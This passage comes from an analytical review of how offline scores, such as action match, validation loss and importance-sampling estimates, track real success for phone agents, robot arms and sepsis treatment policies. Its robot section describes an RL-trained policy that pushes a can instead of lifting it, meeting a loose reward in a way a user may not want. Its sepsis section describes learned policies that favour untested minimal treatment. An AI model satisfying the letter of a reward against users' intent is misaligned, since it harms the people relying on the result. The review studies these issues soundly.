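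Yang and colleagues also compared the 3B agent, whose multiplier adapted to each screen, with versions that used the same multiplier on every screen. The fixed versions finished 19.1% and 20.0% of AndroidWorld tasks, while the adaptive agent finished 25.2%. The researchers concluded that the multiplier should adapt to each screen. But the adaptive multiplier hardly softened any updates, so the result may only show that softening every update was harmful.

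How they selected the training data may also matter. They ran another model ten times on each recorded step and discarded the step if fewer than three answers matched. This removes both labelling errors and steps where the person took an unusual but valid route, so the remaining data probably contain fewer of the ambiguous cases that the softer updates were meant to handle.

### Reasoning and the agent's own history

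Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. Yang and colleagues took the 3B agent trained by action-focused imitation and tested it with and without this reasoning. Without it, step accuracy on Mind2Web rose from 32.0% to 37.1%, but success on AndroidWorld fell from 13.0% to 8.7%. Choosing by Mind2Web alone would therefore have led a developer to switch off reasoning that helped on AndroidWorld.

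The difference between websites and phones may explain part of this result, because step accuracy on AndroidControl also fell slightly, from 44.5% to 42.7%. But on phone benchmarks, Qu and colleagues found that several models matched the recordings more often with reasoning switched off. Reasoning may help more when the agent has to keep track of its own progress, which a test of separate recorded steps hardly requires.

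The test also replaces the agent's own history with the recorded person's. Qu and colleagues' *semi-online* evaluation changes this. When the agent's action matches the recording, its own action and reasoning become part of the history for later steps. Otherwise, the test uses the recorded action. In a comparison of six models, step accuracy measured this way was more closely related to success on AndroidWorld than ordinary step accuracy.

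The agent still gets no credit for a valid alternative and still sees only recorded screens, so the closer relation suggests that an unfamiliar history causes some of the disagreement between step accuracy and task success. The evidence is limited because it comes from only six models.

### Accepting several actions at each step

A more direct remedy is to list other valid actions. Wang and colleagues did this by hand for AgentNetBench, which contains 100 recorded tasks from Windows and macOS. They reported that step accuracy on it closely follows success on OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on a working desktop. Five models appear in both of their main tables of results:

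| Model | Step accuracy on AgentNetBench | Tasks finished on OSWorld, up to 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% |
| OpenAI CUA | 73.1% | 26.0% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% |

The two scores rank the models in the same order except for OpenAI CUA and OpenCUA-7B. But even a crude score could separate agents that finish 3% or 4% of tasks from agents that finish more than 20%. AndroidControl accepts only one action per step, and its scores also agreed fairly well with task success across a wide range of systems. The agreement on AgentNetBench is therefore not enough to show that its longer list of accepted actions helped.

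Wang and colleagues could test this by rescoring the same answers with only the originally recorded action counted as correct. If the new scores correlated just as closely with OSWorld results, the spread in the models' ability would be the likelier explanation. If the wider list of accepted actions mainly improved the ranking of models with similar success rates, it would be correcting a real fault in the single-answer score.

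The one reversal also shows that the list cannot make AgentNetBench test recovery from mistakes, because the benchmark always returns the agent to the recorded route. On OSWorld, OpenCUA-7B trails OpenAI CUA by only 1.7 points with a limit of 15 steps, and one of its three runs scored slightly higher than OpenAI CUA. The gap grows to 3.2 points with 50 steps and 4.8 with 100. Longer attempts give an agent more chances to recover from mistakes.

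Stopping at the right time may matter too. OpenAI CUA declared the task finished at the right step 80.0% of the time, compared with 44.3% for OpenCUA-7B. Every task needs such a declaration, but declarations make up only about 8% of the benchmark's actions, so getting them right has little effect on step accuracy.

OpenCUA-7B had a further advantage on AgentNetBench because Wang and colleagues had trained it on other tasks from the same collection. They acknowledge that this raised its step accuracy relative to the other models. As with GUI-Libra, the match score favored an agent trained on similar recordings, but OpenCUA-7B had learned from them by imitation alone.

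### Task graphs

A list of accepted actions still confines the agent to the recorded screens. *ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), a benchmark of phone tasks described by older adults, instead merges several demonstrations of each task into a graph. Each node is a screen, and each link is an action someone took there. If two demonstrations pass through equivalent screens, the graph joins them there.

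Suppose one person reaches the shopping basket through the search page and pays by card. Another gets there through an earlier order and pays with a digital wallet. When the graph joins their demonstrations at the basket, it accepts all four combinations, including two that nobody demonstrated. An agent succeeds if it reaches the final node and then declares the task finished. A click still counts if it misses its target by up to 50 pixels.

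The graph allows more routes than a single recording, and it tests whether the agent's choices work together. But an agent fails if it takes an action outside the graph, even if that action is sound or easy to undo. The method also depends on identifying equivalent screens correctly. Two shopping baskets may look alike but contain different items, and treating them as the same screen could let an agent be scored as successful with the wrong order.

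Zhan and colleagues used graphs for 119 tasks that involved private accounts or unstable apps and ran another 130 tasks live. The best agent finished 31.1% of the graph tasks, while the best live result was 76.2%. They suggest that the strict graph rules may explain part of the gap, but warn that the two sets contain different tasks and apps.

The rankings also differed. UI-Venus-1.5 had the highest score on the graph tasks, but its live success rate, 50.8%, was the lowest among the four specialised phone agents. The difference in tasks could explain this too. Building graphs for some of the live tasks and running the same agents on both versions could show how often the graph rejects a route that works on the phone.

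## Robot manipulation: action error on demonstrations against task success

Robot arms often learn from teleoperation, in which a person steers the arm through a task many times and a network learns to predict the person's commands. Developers can test the network by comparing its predictions with recordings they kept out of training. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, calls the average difference *action error*:

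$$\text{action error} = \frac{\sum_{n,h,j} \lvert \text{predicted}_{nhj} - \text{recorded}_{nhj} \rvert}{N \times H \times J}$$

The sum covers every frame n, step h and joint j. N is the number of recorded frames, H the number of steps the robot would carry out before planning again, and J the number of joints. If one of six joints is always off by 6 units and the other five are exact, the action error is 1. An error of that size may be harmless while the arm moves through empty space but could make the gripper miss the object at the moment of grasping, and the average gives both moments equal weight.

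Each attempt on the robot takes minutes of a person's attention, and that person has to put the objects back by hand. A reliable offline score would save most of this work. Laboratories still test on the robot because offline scores have often picked bad policies.

### The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss

During training, developers save copies of the network, called *checkpoints*. In most machine learning, they would keep the one with the lowest *validation loss*, which is the training loss computed on held-out data. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, checked this practice by running checkpoints 50 times each in simulation. In one task, Square, an arm fits a square nut over a rod. In another, Transport, two arms move a hammer from a closed container to a bin. The table gives success rates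 for a clone with a memory of recent observations:

| Task and input | Lowest validation loss | Final checkpoint | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, object positions | 7.3% | 74.0% | 84.0% |
| Transport, object positions | 4.0% | 59.3% | 71.3% |
| Square, camera images | 35.3% | 64.7% | 82.0% |
| Transport, camera images | 0.0% | 58.7% | 72.0% |

The last column slightly overstates success because it takes the highest of 30 or 40 noisy results from each training run. The final checkpoint, which involves no such selection, still succeeded more often than the one with the lowest validation loss, by 29 to 67 percentage points. More validation data did not help. When Mandlekar and colleagues set aside 30% of the demonstrations instead of 10%, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss succeeded on Square 2.7% of the time, compared with 80.7% for the best checkpoint.

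Validation loss reached its minimum early, but success kept rising long afterwards. The networks output several possible movements, each with a spread that expresses uncertainty. The loss depends on this learned spread, but Mandlekar and colleagues replaced it with a tiny fixed value when they ran the policies. A network that became overconfident could therefore have a worse loss while choosing better movements, which may partly explain why success kept rising after the loss stopped improving.

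Cowling observed a similar mismatch in newer models that learn to remove artificial noise from a demonstrated movement. Their loss measures how well they do this at every noise level, but the robot carries out only the finished movement. During training, the loss on held-out demonstrations (validation loss) rose to two to five times its starting value, while action error stayed about level or fell by as much as 29%. Validation loss and action error can therefore diverge from each other as well as from task success.

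All the checkpoints in the table come from imitation learning, so they cannot show a bias against RL. Mandlekar and colleagues also compared imitation with offline RL by task success, and imitation did better on human demonstrations. On Square with object positions, the clone's best result was 84.0%, compared with 50.0% for BCQ and 5.3% for CQL, two offline RL methods. On data generated by RL agents, BCQ did better than the clone at lifting a cube (91.3% against 70.7%). Neither BCQ nor CQL could try out its own actions during training, so these results don't apply to RL that learns by trial and error. They do show that imitation can do better than offline RL even when the score doesn't measure similarity to an expert.

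### Stand-in scores when the reward is unknown

Developers who use imitation because they cannot write down a reward still have to choose among the policies it produces. *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2021) tested which proxy metrics work well for this choice, using more than 10,000 agents trained on nine simulated tasks. Five were locomotion tasks, with bodies ranging from a one-legged hopper to a humanoid. In the other four, a robot hand turned a pen, moved an object, opened a door or hammered a nail.

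They used three imitation algorithms: behaviour cloning, adversarial imitation learning, and PWIL, which trains a policy to reduce its distance from the demonstrations. The last two run an RL algorithm with a reward for resembling the expert. The candidate scores were:

- *Action error*, here the squared difference between the agent's and the expert's actions in the expert's states.
- *State divergence*, which compares the states the agent visits when it runs with those in the demonstrations. It uses the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least movement needed to turn one collection of points into the other.
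- *Random network distillation*, in which one network learns to predict the outputs of another on the expert's states. Its predictions get worse in unfamiliar states, which indicates that the agent has strayed.
- *Imitation return*, the total reward that the imitation algorithm itself derives from the demonstrations.

Hussenot and colleagues then simulated 100 developers for each algorithm and task. Each developer tried 25 training configurations, chose one by a stand-in score, and then learned the true reward of the chosen configuration. Choosing by state divergence gave the best results for all three algorithms. When developers also used it to choose the algorithm, their policies earned about as much reward as the demonstrator. Choosing by action error gave worse results, although the chosen configurations earned at least 75% of the demonstrator's reward in some cases.

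Action error also favoured behaviour cloning. Developers who used it to choose the algorithm did about as well as if they had always picked cloning, even where another algorithm was better. *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* plots individual models in an appendix, and those with the lowest action error were trained by cloning, although they clearly did not perform best.

This result is direct evidence that a similarity score can rank clones above better policies trained with an RL algorithm. Hussenot and colleagues suggest metric alignment as the cause, since cloning minimises the same error that the score measures. The RL policies were also trained to resemble the expert, so the result shows that alignment can matter even without a reward for doing the task. It does not show how many of the RL policies' departures from the expert's actions were valid alternatives.

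State divergence is also a similarity score, and its Wasserstein distance is close to what PWIL minimises, which could favour PWIL in a comparison between algorithms. But state divergence was also the best metric for choosing among clones, which do not train on it. Its main practical advantage over action error is probably that it is measured by running the policy, so it reflects where small errors lead. Developers therefore need a robot or a simulator, but not a reward.

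### Correlations for vision-language-action models

Many newer robot policies are *vision-language-action* (VLA) models, large networks that receive camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Cowling tested two of them, SmolVLA and π0.5, along with two smaller policies, ACT and Diffusion Policy. Each policy controlled an inexpensive arm that had to pick up a green ball from among red balls and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained the policies on 12 to 200 demonstrations and compared 82 checkpoints in 930 attempts on the real robot.

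If action error predicts success, the correlation should be negative. Cowling also simulated the correlation that would appear if success depended only on the number of demonstrations:

| Policy | Correlation between action error and success | Expected from the number of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle starts removed | −0.48 | −0.48 |
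| Diffusion Policy, full recordings | −0.23 | −0.34 |

More demonstrations lowered action error and raised task success, which accounts for nearly all of the agreement between the two measures. Among checkpoints trained on the same number of demonstrations, action error did not predict which would succeed more often.

Between policies, those with lower errors tended to succeed less often. With 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success rate was +0.90. Diffusion Policy trained on full recordings had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts. With five entries, a correlation that strong in either direction would arise by chance about one time in twelve. The errors also cover different lengths of time, from 24 steps for Diffusion Policy to 100 for ACT, and predictions get worse further ahead.

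SmolVLA and π0.5 allow a fairer comparison because Cowling scored both over 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were nearly equal (4.98 and 5.11), but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of attempts and π0.5 in 73%. The main difference was that SmolVLA often did not move the arm at all. When it did, it succeeded 71% of the time, about as often as π0.5.

Held-out demonstrations cannot reveal this failure, because the person always started moving eventually. In the idle frames at the beginning of a recording, the correct prediction is to stay still, so a policy that never starts moving gets a perfect score on them. When Cowling removed these frames from the training data, Diffusion Policy's success rose from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70. Testing only on the expert's states hides such failures, which can reverse a ranking even if every policy uses the same strategy.

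Among attempts in which SmolVLA moved the arm, the correlation between action error and success was −0.81. Part of this correlation probably again reflects the number of demonstrations, but it suggests that action error is more useful when attempts in which the arm didn't move are excluded.

Cowling also suggests that ACT may have had the highest error, despite succeeding often, because more than one movement can be valid. Diffusion Policy and the VLA models choose one of several plausible movements and may be penalised when the person chose another, while ACT tends towards an average movement. But avoiding this penalty should make ACT's error lower than the others', so its longer scoring period is a better explanation.

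Other results are more favourable to offline scores. In *The Great March 100* (2026), a set of robot tasks, three models showed a clear inverse correlation between action error and success on a physical robot. Diffusion Policy had larger errors there and succeeded less than a quarter of the time on most tasks, whereas in Cowling's experiment it performed poorly despite its low error. But three models can easily be ranked correctly by chance, particularly if one is much weaker than the others.

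In a larger test, Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, ran 281 imitation policies, including versions of π0.5, in about 1,700 attempts to grasp and plug in a network cable with a robot hand. They found no consistent relation between validation loss and success. Only five of 67 offline measures reliably predicted whether the robot would insert the connector, with correlations of −0.70 to −0.80, and only among 21 checkpoints of one kind of policy. These five measure how short, direct and smooth the predicted movement is, so they could rate a good policy highly even if it moves differently from the person. None of the 67 predicted whether the robot would pick up the connector, possibly because grasps fail at first contact, which recordings cannot reproduce.

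The strongest result across different policies comes from *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026), which proposes an offline score other than action error. The score, for which higher is better, had a correlation of +0.83 with success across five policies that had attempted 40 tasks on real robots. With only five policies, the 95% interval is roughly −0.2 to 0.99, so the true relation could be very strong or absent. The paper also reports that, among 12 VLA models tested in simulation, those with better scores tended to succeed more often.

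An offline score can also help with decisions other than ranking finished policies. *DataMIL* (2025) used one to select the most useful tenth of a training set for four simulated tasks. The resulting policies succeeded only slightly less often than those trained on data selected by running policies. Cowling likewise recommends action error for deciding when to stop training, but not for choosing between kinds of policy.

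### A robot that pushed instead of lifting

The policies in these correlation studies learned mainly from demonstrations. Li, Zuo and colleagues (September 2025) continued training a VLA model by trial and error in *SimpleVLA-RL*. In one task, Move Can Pot from the simulated two-armed benchmark RoboTwin 2.0, the robot has to move a can next to a pot. Every demonstration showed the robot grasping the can, carrying it and putting it down. After RL, the model had learned to push the can into place instead.

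The reward was 1 if the robot completed the task and 0 otherwise, so pushing and carrying earned the same amount. Li and colleagues used GRPO, the algorithm that also trained the phone agents, and encouraged varied attempts by making the model's choices more random during training. They also left out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Success on Move Can Pot depended on how many demonstrations the model had learned from before RL:

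| Demonstrations | Success before RL | Success after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 9.4% | 51.6% |
| 1,000 | 28.1% | 61.2% |

Without demonstrations, the model never succeeded, so it had no reward to learn from. But it succeeded far more often with 100 demonstrations and RL than with 1,000 demonstrations and imitation alone. Li and colleagues do not report how many successes came from pushing, so some of the improvement may come from better grasping.

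A score based on the hand's path would heavily penalise pushing the can instead of lifting it. Suppose the demonstration lasts 150 steps and the hand carries the can 10 centimetres above the table for 60 of them. If a policy pushes the can along the same line with the hand at table height, its hand is 10 centimetres too low for those 60 steps, so its average distance from the demonstrated path is 4 centimetres even if every other step is identical. A clone that stays within 1 centimetre of the path but drops the can would get a better score.

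Action error on recorded frames is harder to predict. Many of those frames show the can already in the gripper, a state the policy no longer reaches once it has learned to push the can. Because the model was first trained to imitate demonstrations, it might still carry the can from there much as the person did, with higher error mainly around the grasp. Li and colleagues report success but not action error, so they observed a valid alternative but did not measure the bias against it. They could do so by computing action error on the same held-out demonstrations for the model before and after RL.

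Whether pushing is valid depends on what the user wanted. RLinf's *基于 RoboTwin 的强化学习训练*, a Chinese-language guide to RL on the benchmark, describes the task as moving the can beside the pot, and pushing does that. A separate task, Lift Pot, explicitly calls for lifting the pot with both arms. A user who wanted the can lifted, perhaps because it was open or the table scratched easily, would not be satisfied with a push, but the reward for Move Can Pot would still be 1.

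Pushing may also work less well outside the simulator, where friction could tip the can over. Li and colleagues tested their method on real arms, and average success rose from 17.5% to 38.5%, but Move Can Pot was not one of the four tasks.

An action-match score would drop if the robot stopped lifting the can, but it would also drop if the hand took a different but harmless route. If lifting matters, the success test can require the can to leave the table before it reaches the pot. Pushing the can would then fail the test, while any safe way of carrying it would still pass.

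## Sepsis treatment: judging new policies from records of what doctors did

Since closed-loop tests would put patients at risk, researchers who train treatment policies by RL use past records to estimate how many patients would have survived under a new policy. This score measures survival and does not directly reward a policy for copying doctors. But the records show only what happened after the treatments doctors gave, so they contain little information about a policy that would have treated patients differently.

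### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels to raise blood pressure. Doctors vary widely in how much of each they give and when. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented an RL policy for these decisions in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

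The study used 17,083 intensive care admissions from MIMIC-III, a database from a Boston teaching hospital. It divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps and sorted the steps into 750 states, each a group of similar readings. Each of the two treatments had five dose levels, one for no dose and four for ranges that contained equal numbers of recorded doses. That makes 25 possible combinations at each step.

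They then built a simple model of the illness by counting how often patients moved from one state to another after each combination. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. The policy iteration algorithm found the combination with the highest expected return in each state. Komorowski and colleagues repeated the process 500 times on different selections of the data. They kept the policy whose expected return had the highest lower confidence bound when evaluated on patients held out from training.

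The final test used 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals, with survival to discharge as the outcome. The doctors' treatment had an estimated value of 56.9, and the AI Clinician's had 84.5. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid on average and would have given patients vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Komorowski and colleagues reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones.

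The estimated value is hard to believe once it is converted into deaths. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give a rough formula for a group with mortality m and an average of T steps:

$$V \approx \gamma^{T} \times 100\,(1 - 2m)$$

Over 14 steps, about the average in MIMIC-III, the doctors' value of 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of 17%, close to the actual 16.4%. The AI Clinician's value of 84.5 corresponds to about 1%. Better doses of two treatments are unlikely to prevent more than nine in ten deaths, so much of the difference probably comes from how the values were estimated.

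### Weighting patients by agreement

That method, *importance sampling*, estimates the value of a new policy from records made under an old one. It multiplies each patient's outcome R by a weight w and averages the results over all N patients:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n \qquad\qquad w_n = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Suppose a patient's record has two steps. In similar cases, doctors gave the recorded treatment 50% of the time at the first step and 20% at the second, while the new policy would give it 90% and 60% of the time. The weight is 0.9/0.5 × 0.6/0.2, or 5.4, because this course of treatment would be 5.4 times as common under the new policy. If the new policy would never give one of the two treatments, the weight is 0 and the patient's outcome has no effect on the estimate.

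Many learned policies recommend a single dose in each state. A patient then counts only if the doctors gave the recommended dose at every step. If they did so half the time, independently at each step, the chance of a complete match over 10 steps is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Out of 20,000 patients, about 20 remain:

| Agreement at each step | Patients remaining out of 20,000 after 10 steps |
|---|---|
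| 90% | 6,974 |
| 70% | 565 |
| 50% | 20 |
| 30% | 0.1 |

If four of the 20 remaining patients died, the observed mortality would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 44%. That interval would be too wide to show whether a treatment saved several lives per hundred patients.

The number of patients that an estimate really depends on is its *effective sample size*. Gottesman and colleagues count the patients whose weight is not zero. When weights vary, researchers often use a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish, which *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, also applies:

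$$ESS = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

One hundred patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 100. If one patient has a weight of 99 and the others each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size falls to about 4.

Gottesman and colleagues trained a sepsis policy on MIMIC-III and tested it on the records of 3,855 other patients. On average, only 25 of these patients received treatment that matched the policy throughout. Their records averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients, because a short record has fewer chances for a mismatch. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment fully matched the records of only 167 patients.

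### How missing evidence can favour an imitator

The match score counted an error when a phone agent took a different route from the recorded one, whereas importance sampling drops a patient when the doctors' treatment differs from the policy's. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) write in a reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, that little can be inferred where the policy and the doctors differ, whichever was right. Disagreement with doctors therefore makes the estimate of patient survival under a policy uncertain, but does not by itself lower it.

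The uncertainty can still favour an imitator, depending on how researchers choose between policies. A good clone that took its most probable action would follow the policy of always picking the doctors' most common treatment. Suppose that 80% of the remaining patients survived under both this policy and the RL policy, and that all of them had equal weight. The lower end of the 95% interval would be 74% for the imitator, with 167 patients, and 64% for the RL policy, with 25. A hospital that adopted the policy with the higher lower bound would choose the imitator, although the observed survival was the same.

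Choosing the policy with the highest estimate would have the opposite effect. An estimate from 25 patients can easily be far too high by chance, so with many candidates, the chosen policy would often be one for which the records contain little evidence.

In the tests by Gottesman and colleagues, plain importance sampling gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. Other estimators reduce the variance but have other problems. *Weighted* importance sampling, for example, keeps the estimate within the range by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. But if only one patient has a nonzero weight, the estimate is that patient's outcome.

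Komorowski and colleagues used a weighted estimator and softened their policy so that it gave the recommended combination 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% among the other 24. This gives every patient some weight, but a single mismatch divides the weight by about 2,400 relative to a match on an equally common treatment, so patients with mismatches have very little influence.

The confidence bounds came from *bootstrapping*, or repeating the estimate on random resamples of the same patients. If the few patients with large weights all happened to survive, nearly every resample would show high survival and the bounds would be misleadingly narrow. The effective sample size would reveal that the estimate depended on only a few patients.

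Researchers can also build a model of the illness from the records and run the new policy in it. This uses data from every patient, but the model's predictions for treatments that doctors rarely gave are guesses. Gottesman and colleagues calculated that, with their discount factor of 0.95, a policy under which nobody died would have a value of about 50 for stays of normal length. Their model's estimate for the RL policy was about 70. *Doubly robust* estimators combine a model with importance weights, and one of these also produced a higher estimate for the RL policy than for the doctors. The apparent advantage disappeared with a weighted estimator that used no model.

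### The policy of giving nothing

Never giving fluids or vasopressors scored highest under the model-free estimator. Only patients who had received neither treatment matched this policy, and they were less ill than the rest. In principle, the estimator corrects for this by giving large weights to untreated patients in severe shock, so that they stand in for the many who were treated. But doctors hardly ever leave such patients untreated, so the records contain too few of them for this to work.

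Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out the same oddity in the AI Clinician's published results. In most of the 500 models, giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment. They argued that the AI Clinician benefited from the same flaw. When a very sick patient died despite good care, the death counted against the doctors but hardly affected the AI Clinician's score if its policy would have chosen other doses.

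They also tried to re-create the policy, using data from 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had received both treatments. The re-created policy had an estimated value of 40, which they equate with a mortality of about 30%, compared with 40% among the actual patients. But it recommended no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that this was a different model, built from a small fraction of their data that included only patients given both treatments, and that nothing can be proved from a single patient. Both objections are fair. They also argued that importance sampling cannot compare the no-drug policy with the others, because it evaluates that policy only on the healthiest patients. They added that the AI Clinician would have recommended no treatment most of the time if it had benefited from the same bias,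 but it recommended more vasopressors than the doctors gave.

This last argument is weaker. Policy iteration chose the doses using the model of the illness, and importance sampling then selected among the 500 finished policies. A flaw in the estimator could therefore inflate the AI Clinician's score without pushing its recommendations towards no treatment. The reply shows that the policy was not simply the no-drug policy, but reporting its effective sample size would have given better evidence that the estimate was sound.

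### Plots of mortality against the dose gap

The AI Clinician paper's other main evidence was a pair of plots. For each patient, Komorowski and colleagues averaged the difference between the dose given and the dose recommended, then plotted mortality against this gap. For both treatments the curve was U-shaped, and mortality was lowest where the gap was near zero. The plots seem to show that patients did best when doctors happened to follow the policy.

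Gottesman and colleagues made the same kind of plot for their own RL policy and also got a U-shaped curve. They got U-shaped curves again for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. For vasopressors, all three curves were indistinguishable.

Differences in how ill the patients were can produce this shape. Suppose 100 mildly ill patients received no fluid and five died, while 100 severely ill patients received a litre each and 40 died. Suppose also that 60 of the severely ill patients would have died without fluid. For a policy of never giving fluid, the gap is zero in the mild group and one litre in the severe group. Mortality is 5% where the doctors' treatment matched the policy and 40% where it did not, but following the policy for every patient would have caused 20 more deaths.

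A more sensible policy can produce the other arm of the U in a similar way. It recommends large doses mainly for very sick patients, so patients who received much less than it recommended also have high mortality.

The dose levels help explain why such different policies give similar plots. The AI Clinician's fluid levels were none, 1–50, 50–180, 180–530 and more than 530 millilitres in four hours, but the plot's axis extended to 1,200 millilitres in each direction. On that scale, recommending 30 millilitres looks almost the same as recommending none. So unless a policy recommends the highest level, the gap between its dose and the doctor's is close to the doctor's dose itself, and the plot mostly shows that sicker patients receive more fluid.

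Averaging adds another error, which Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge in their reply. A patient who received a litre more than the policy recommended and later a litre less has an average gap of zero, as if the doctors had followed the policy exactly. When Komorowski and colleagues added up the absolute differences instead, the plots looked different.

These plots also cannot be used to compare a clone with a reinforcement learner, because a policy that copied every dose would have no gaps to plot. But the method was still in use in 2022, when *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* reported that mortality was mostly lower when its policy and the doctors differed little.

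### Reasons to stay close to recorded practice

There is better reason to be suspicious of a policy that departs from expert practice in intensive care than in Go, where an unusual move can at most lose a game.

Doctors may act on information that the records lack. Suppose a doctor hears fluid in a patient's lungs and stops giving intravenous fluids. If the database contains only blood pressure and laboratory results, the policy treats this patient like others with the same numbers and may recommend another litre. In the data, that recommendation looks like a valid alternative to the doctor's decision, but it could harm the patient. Missing information also distorts the estimated value of a policy, and collecting more data on the same variables cannot correct this.

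Learned policies can also favor treatments that doctors rarely tried. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients receive aggressive treatment and many still die, so the algorithm estimated that something doctors hardly ever tried might work better. They advise researchers to consider only actions with enough data and only policies fairly similar to the doctors'. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) concludes that RL from records will be most reliable for refining existing practice.

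A policy's departures from practice may also be arbitrary. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states and repeated the process from different random starting points, the resulting policies chose the same treatment as the original policy only 26% of the time. Most of the recommendations therefore depended on the random starting point, and a doctor had little reason to follow one version over another.

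Komorowski and colleagues built some caution into the AI Clinician by excluding transitions that appeared fewer than five times. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the treatment combination it recommended more than 5% of the time. That threshold is low, since each of the 25 combinations would have a 4% share if doctors chose them all equally often, yet nearly a third of the states did not meet it.

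Restricting a policy to treatments that doctors used raises its agreement with them. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021), the policy could not recommend vasopressors in any state where no doctor had used them. The paper notes that this left fewer opportunities to disagree about vasopressors than about fluids. High agreement in such a study results partly from the restrictions, so it is weaker evidence that the policy learned good medicine.

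The safety argument also doesn't establish that doctors choose the best doses. Jeter and colleagues said that the two thirds of patients who never received vasopressors did not need the AI Clinician's help. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this treats the doctors' decisions as the gold standard, when the purpose of the research is to find out whether more patients should receive low doses. Keeping an untested policy close to doctors' practice reduces its risk but also limits how much it can improve on that practice.

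### Agreement scores in newer studies

Recent studies still report agreement with doctors, but they use it in different ways. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) lists it separately from policy quality and safety. The paper interprets a low probability for the doctor's action as a sign that the policy rates that action as poor, but it could equally mean that the policy is wrong.

*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) calculates an agreement score for each patient. It takes the absolute difference between the given and proposed doses, divides it by the maximum dose, averages over drugs and time, and subtracts the result from 1. If the patient receives 6 units of a drug with a maximum of 10 and the policy proposes 4, agreement at that step is 0.8. Using the absolute difference prevents overdoses and underdoses from cancelling out, which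 they did in the AI Clinician's plots. The study then correlates agreement with mortality, but differences in how ill patients were could still produce the correlation.

Regression can adjust for recorded differences. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses it to relate outcomes to doctors' disagreement with each policy, partly because the policies had different rewards, so their values could not be compared. Like the plots, regression cannot adjust for what the doctor knew but nobody recorded.

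The evidence for VentPilot, an RL system for ventilator settings published in October 2026, is similar. According to Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), patients whose care was closer to its recommendations had 5.0 more days without a ventilator at one hospital and 3.1 more at another. Nobody had assigned those patients to care guided by VentPilot.

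Effective sample sizes are also still often small. The stroke study had an effective sample size of 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.21%, and one patient's weight reached 9.8 × 10¹⁴. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) cites an earlier sepsis study with an effective sample size of 3.33 out of 2,531. It also reports 2.46 out of 500 for a method fitted to the doctors' own actions. Training a policy to imitate doctors is therefore not enough to make its performance measurable, because small differences between the policy's and the doctors' action probabilities multiply over a long stay.

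### Randomised trials of earlier treatment

In 2025, the OVISS study used RL to decide when patients with septic shock, a severe form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure, should start vasopressin, an additional vasopressor. The training data came from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals, according to the European intensive care society's summary, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (ESICM, 2025). Doctors had given vasopressin to 31% of patients, whereas the policy recommended it for 87% and recommended starting it earlier. Patients whose treatment agreed with the policy had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81). Lesnick, reviewing the study for JournalFeed, called it interesting but not a reason to change practice, while a clinician quoted by CHEST Physician took it to show that earlier vasopressin improves outcomes.

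In November 2026, Deutsches Ärzteblatt reported a randomised trial in which earlier vasopressin did not improve mortality or other outcomes. The trial was probably VASSPR. The early strategy in VASSPR's plan, as summarised by the University of Aberdeen, adds vasopressin once other vasopressors reach 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The OVISS policy typically recommended adding it at 0.20, and doctors had waited until 0.37.

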